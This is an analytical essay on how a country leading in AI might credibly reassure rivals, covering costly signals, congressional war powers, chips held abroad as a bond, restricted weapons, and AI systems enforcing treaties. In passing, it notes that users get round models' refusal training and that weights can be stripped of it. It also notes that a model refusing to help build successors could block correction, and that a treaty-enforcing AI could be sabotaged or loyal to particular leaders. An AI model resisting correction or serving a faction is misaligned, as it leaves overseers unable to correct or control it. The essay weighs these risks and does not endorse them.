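| Sunk cost | Now | No | An expensive gift of vaccines to a rival |
| Instalment cost | Later, perhaps every year | No | A fixed yearly payment to an international fund |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
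| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third country |

Sunk costs can make a threat more convincing. A state that is willing to fight has more reason to pay for moving its army to the border than a bluffing state does, so the expense is some evidence that the threat is real. But an aggressive state has more reason to pay for reassurance than a peaceful one does, because it has more to gain from avoiding an early war.

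Suppose that the leading state would lose 20 in a war, and that it could persuade its rival not to attack by making a large sacrifice as a sign of goodwill. A restrained state would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state that also expects to gain 100 by exploiting its lead later would sacrifice up to 120. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of state it faces.

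Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them however it behaves. A state with a decisive lead could also stop paying them.

Tying hands can work because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. In this example, a penalty of 100 would stop even the aggressive state, so the rival would not need to find out which kind of state it faced. The same penalty would deter a new government, as long as its leaders did not expect to gain more than 100 by breaking the promise.

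Such a penalty is hard to find. Governments often bind themselves by making public promises and relying on voters or other states to punish them if they break one. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their own country benefits. Other governments can normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate, but a state with a decisive lead may not need their cooperation. Its leaders might still prefer being admired to ruling by force, but Patell and Guest doubt that this preference would be enough by itself to restrain them.

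Reducible costs rely on material benefits rather than reputation. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. It pays for them immediately but recovers some of the cost if war comes, because fewer of its people die. A state that wanted to show restraint would need a cost that it could recover by keeping the peace.

Experiments suggest that people respond to more kinds of signal than this theory implies. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a fictional country that threatened war over territory, and varied the kind and size of the cost attached to the threat. All four kinds of signal made the threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how members of Israel's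 parliament judged a country's resolve.

But these experiments were about resolve, which sunk costs can reveal. Expensive gestures of restraint might also impress people, even when an aggressive state would make the same gestures. A government that feared for its survival would have good reason to be more suspicious than a survey respondent.

### Promises in software and in law

Patell and Guest's proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. The United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter to respect sovereignty. The government would find it harder to break that promise if American AI systems refused to help.

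Training AI models to refuse weapons work would not be a complete guarantee. Users have often found ways to make models do things they were trained to refuse, and anyone with a model's weights can remove such training cheaply. A rival would therefore have to verify that nobody had altered the known models and that no secret ones existed. Even blocking all weapons work might not be enough, because ordinary research in materials or biology can lead to weapons.

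The restriction would also have to carry over to later models. A system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked it, but Patell and Guest warn that such a refusal might prevent people from correcting a faulty AI. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to drop its restrictions also gives rivals a reason to doubt that limits in a company's software would bind the American government.

Another proposal is to give Congress more control over disarming first strikes. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without seeking its approval. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities.

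AI could make such gaps matter much more. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required presidents to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week. A strike by automated weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations, or inform only eight of its leaders. Patell and Guest propose tightening these rules, but Congress has enacted none of the recent reform bills they discuss.

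Even an imperfect check by Congress can be useful. If a rival puts the chance of an aggressive president at 30% and thinks Congress would block such a president half the time, the risk falls to 15%, below the level at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. But Congress might approve of exploiting the lead, or find out too late to stop it.

Patell and Guest also suggest informing more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that rely on AI, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. New rules for AI weapons could backfire, though, if rivals took them as evidence that the United States was about to have such weapons.

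### Chips as a bond

A more ambitious idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. Let *G* be what the United States would gain by exploiting its lead, *F* the value of the bond, and *q* the chance that it would actually lose the bond if it broke its promise. Restraint pays only if

*q* × *F* ≥ *G*.

If exploiting the lead is worth 50 and the chance of losing the bond is 80%, the bond must be worth at least 62.5. If the lead grows until exploiting it is worth 200, and American forces become good enough at recovering the bond to cut the chance of losing it to 40%, the bond must be worth at least 500. A growing lead therefore increases the temptation to exploit it and makes the punishment less likely.

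The bond may also become less valuable to its owner. If AI made the American economy grow by 30% a year, a fixed sum would halve relative to the economy in under three years. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the bond over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But few governments would give up dominance over their rivals to get such artefacts back.

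Setting a date for the bond's return gives an aggressive state a reason to wait until then. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 100 five years away is still worth 59 today. The delay would help mainly if rivals could use it to catch up or negotiate a better arrangement.

AI chips are a promising form of bond. The United States could place many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so the bond would not need a return date. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

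Suppose the United States had two million chips and kept one million of them abroad. It would lose half its computing power if it broke its promise not to exploit its lead. But if its total grew to 16 million and the number abroad stayed the same, it would lose only about 6%. It would have to keep sending half of each new batch abroad to keep half its chips at risk.

The host would need to be willing to confront a state that had just shown it could defeat a major power. It would also have to act quickly, because the United States might try to recover the chips while attacking its rival. Patell and Guest consider the need to attack the host and the rival at once a partial safeguard. A small host might still give in to American threats, while a powerful one might demand favours in return for leaving the chips alone.

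All sides would also have to agree on what counts as exploiting a lead. An invasion obviously would, but a long campaign of hacking and economic pressure might do serious damage without clearly breaking the agreement.

### Weapons that can only defend

The United States could also limit what its weapons can do. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use for attack. A simple version might be a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. A more advanced version would fire only after detecting that an attack had begun.

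A rival would have to be confident that the United States could not remove the limits and lacked enough ordinary weapons to attack without the restricted ones. The restricted weapons would also have to resist deception, since their owner could fake an incoming attack to unlock them and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would have reason to argue for rules that it secretly knew how to evade. A limit based on location would be easier to agree on, because a weapon can detect its location more reliably than it can detect who started a war.

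Even a purely defensive missile shield can help an attacker by stopping retaliation from whatever forces survive a first strike. Active shields would therefore not reassure a nuclear rival unless the United States also limited the forces it could use to attack.

Patell and Guest also describe an arrangement in which an American first strike would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month.

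That mechanism punished a state much weaker than the ones enforcing it. An automatic penalty for the United States would have to work against the strongest state in the world, and a false alarm could leave American defences disabled during a real attack. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept limits this severe today.

### How much reassurance is enough?

If rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them, it would be very hard to reassure them completely. Patell and Guest argue that real governments are less certain than this, so partial reassurance may be enough.

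Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is, Beijing sees a 70% chance that the United States will gain it, and if that happens, an 80% chance that Washington will use it to threaten China's survival. Beijing therefore puts the chance of all three at about 34%. If it would attack at anything above 20%, as in the earlier example, this estimate is high enough for it to attack.

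Measures that cut the last figure from 80% to 40% would lower the total to about 17%, so Beijing would wait. If Beijing were already certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the same measures would leave the risk at 40% and not prevent an attack.

The commitment might also need to last only until China caught up. Chinese models are only months behind, so a promise that held for a few years could be useful even if nobody believed it would hold forever. A temporary promise is less reassuring if AI research accelerates, because China might then fall too far behind to catch up before the promise stopped holding.

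Washington could not observe Beijing's estimates, so it might not learn that its assurances had failed until China attacked. Regular diplomacy could provide some warning, and it would let each new American government renew the commitment. However, Washington could give private assurances without sacrificing anything, so they would work best alongside a step that required some sacrifice.

### Victors and outside guarantors

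Some powerful states have accepted limits on their power. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argued that the winners of major wars can make their dominance last longer by restraining it. After 1945 the United States worked with western Europe through institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund. These gave weaker states a say in American decisions and some protection against domination and abandonment. In return, the weaker states accepted American leadership.

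The United States still needed its allies' bases and support against the Soviet Union, so it had reasons to keep its promises that a state with a decisive lead might not have. It also kept some freedom to change the rules. In 1971, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which had been a central commitment of the post-war monetary system. The institutions reassured allies much more than rivals. NATO, for example, existed largely to oppose the Soviet Union, which had no seat in it.

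*International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) distinguishes institutions that commit states to future behaviour from those that act as costly signals, and describes the commitments as weak. A country about to gain a decisive lead would signal little by joining an institution that an aggressive country would also join. To reassure rivals, the institution would need to be able to constrain the United States even after the shift in power.

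Civil wars are a closer parallel in one respect, because a group that gives up its weapons has to trust an opponent that may keep an army. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) reports that negotiations settled 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Civil-war negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed when none did.

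In a later book covering every civil war from 1940 to 1992, Walter divides peacemaking into deciding to negotiate, reaching a compromise and carrying out the terms. Resolving the original dispute is not enough if neither side feels safe implementing the deal.

This is strong evidence for the commitment problem, but outside powers may choose to guarantee the settlements that already look most likely to last. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. In El Salvador, the government and the rebels made peace in 1992 with United Nations observers in the country but no foreign army ready to force either side to keep the agreement.

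Nobody could act as guarantor in a dispute between the United States and China. A third country could hold chips or report violations, but it could not defend the weaker side against a rival with a decisive lead.

### Protecting a programme while reassuring rivals

A country that expects to take the lead also has to consider how to protect its AI programme if reassurance fails. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three approaches:

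- **Protect and preempt:** make attacks likely to fail, or strike first at the weapons a rival would use.
- **Threaten and respond:** make an attack too costly by promising retaliation.
- **Reassure and reward:** make peace more attractive than attacking.

Protection does not depend on promises, but the country has to pay for it in advance, and a determined rival can look for whatever is still exposed. Striking first at the rival's weapons could start the war the strategy is meant to prevent.

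Retaliation can be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces. But a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI programme if it could damage the leader's more. Mueller therefore thinks retaliation would probably have to hurt the attacking country in other ways too, which makes the threat riskier to carry out. Stating clearly what would trigger retaliation makes the threat more credible but also shows a rival how far it can safely go.

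The approaches also conflict with each other. Mueller points out that a country cannot make its AI programme as safe as possible and leave it vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Suppose American data centres are worth 100 and a rival has a 60% chance of destroying them if the United States exploits its lead. The expected loss is 60, which outweighs a gain of 50. If the United States hardens the data centres and cuts that chance to 20%, the expected loss falls to 20, less than the gain. But leaving the data centres exposed would let the rival attack even if the United States kept its promise.

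Placing chips in a third country could ease this conflict. Only the host would directly control those chips, and the United States could leave them at risk while hardening its data centres at home. The rival would have a possible way to punish a broken promise, but not an easy target for a preventive attack.

Mueller thinks some protective measures do little to threaten others, and he recommends better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack. Spare capacity is another option that adds little offensive power, but a state that had it would be harder to punish for breaking a promise. Better identification is safer because it discourages covert attacks without shielding an aggressive state from the consequences of its actions.

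Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, whereas under MAIM they would threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. The United States would also use new capabilities with restraint, watch foreign AI programmes closely, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the strategy is making American society and its AI infrastructure more resilient.

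Mazarr argues that MAIM misunderstands why the Cold War stayed peaceful. He thinks the peace rested on secure retaliation, not on a constant threat to strike first. He wants a similar balance for AI, in which no country could use superintelligence to attack another and escape punishment.

Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to remove the danger. Some of his other measures may conflict. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities would help protect them, but if China did the same, American intelligence would have more trouble following its progress. The strategy is best suited to the gradual, uneven progress he expects, which would give both governments time to correct mistakes.

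Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which aims to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes while keeping as many options open as possible. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it.

This approach has the advantage of not depending on a rival's good faith. But the rival may not be able to tell protection from preparation for an attack. A system that tracks missile trucks for defense could also help the United States destroy them first. Rideout would be more reassuring if the United States put backup systems and repairs ahead of new weapons and accepted some limits on what its weapons could do.

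### AI systems that enforce treaties

If no country can guarantee a deal between the strongest states, perhaps an AI system could. *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a speculative online essay, credits this idea to Buck Shlegeris. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one.

The essay suggests that rival states could give an AI system control of their weapons and instruct it to follow agreed rules indefinitely. In the dispute over the strait, a system that controlled both navies could hold the rising state to the original division of the tolls. The declining state would then have no reason to attack early. The states might start with small agreements and gradually extend them.

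Rivals could try to build an enforcer they both trust by jointly training a new AI, inspecting each other's models, or keeping the model's weights in joint custody. But inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how it will behave. One side might also secretly sabotage the joint system, and both would need to trust the tests for sabotage.

The essay replies that the states need only enough confidence to prefer the agreement to the alternative. In the earlier example, two states dispute a prize worth 100, and war is worth 50 to State A and 30 to State B. Suppose an AI-enforced deal would give A 60 and B 40, but each fears that the other has secretly gained control of the enforcer and will take everything. A will accept the deal if it puts this risk below about 17%, and B will accept if it puts the risk below 25%. A risk of one in five would therefore be too high for A.

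The states might not reach this level of confidence in time. AI capable enough to enforce a treaty might also be capable enough to give one state a decisive advantage, and that state could stop negotiating while the others were still testing the enforcer. The essay acknowledges this possibility. A reader commented that higher stakes could also push states into war by making uncertainty about who will win intolerable. The proposal works only if AI helps rivals make trustworthy agreements before it gives them reason to fight.

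Handing over the weapons would also be dangerous, because a state that gave up control first would be exposed until the other followed. A similar problem defeated the Baruch Plan. Dividing the handover into small steps could reduce the danger, as long as neither side could gain a decisive advantage by stopping partway.

Even a successful agreement might be bad for most people. The essay acknowledges that the agreement's terms would reflect who held power when the states signed it. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, those leaders could take everyone else's share and make the arrangement permanent. Governments would also have a strong incentive to gain as much power as possible before the terms were set. Countries without powerful AI or large armed forces would have little influence over the agreement and might never get another chance to change it.
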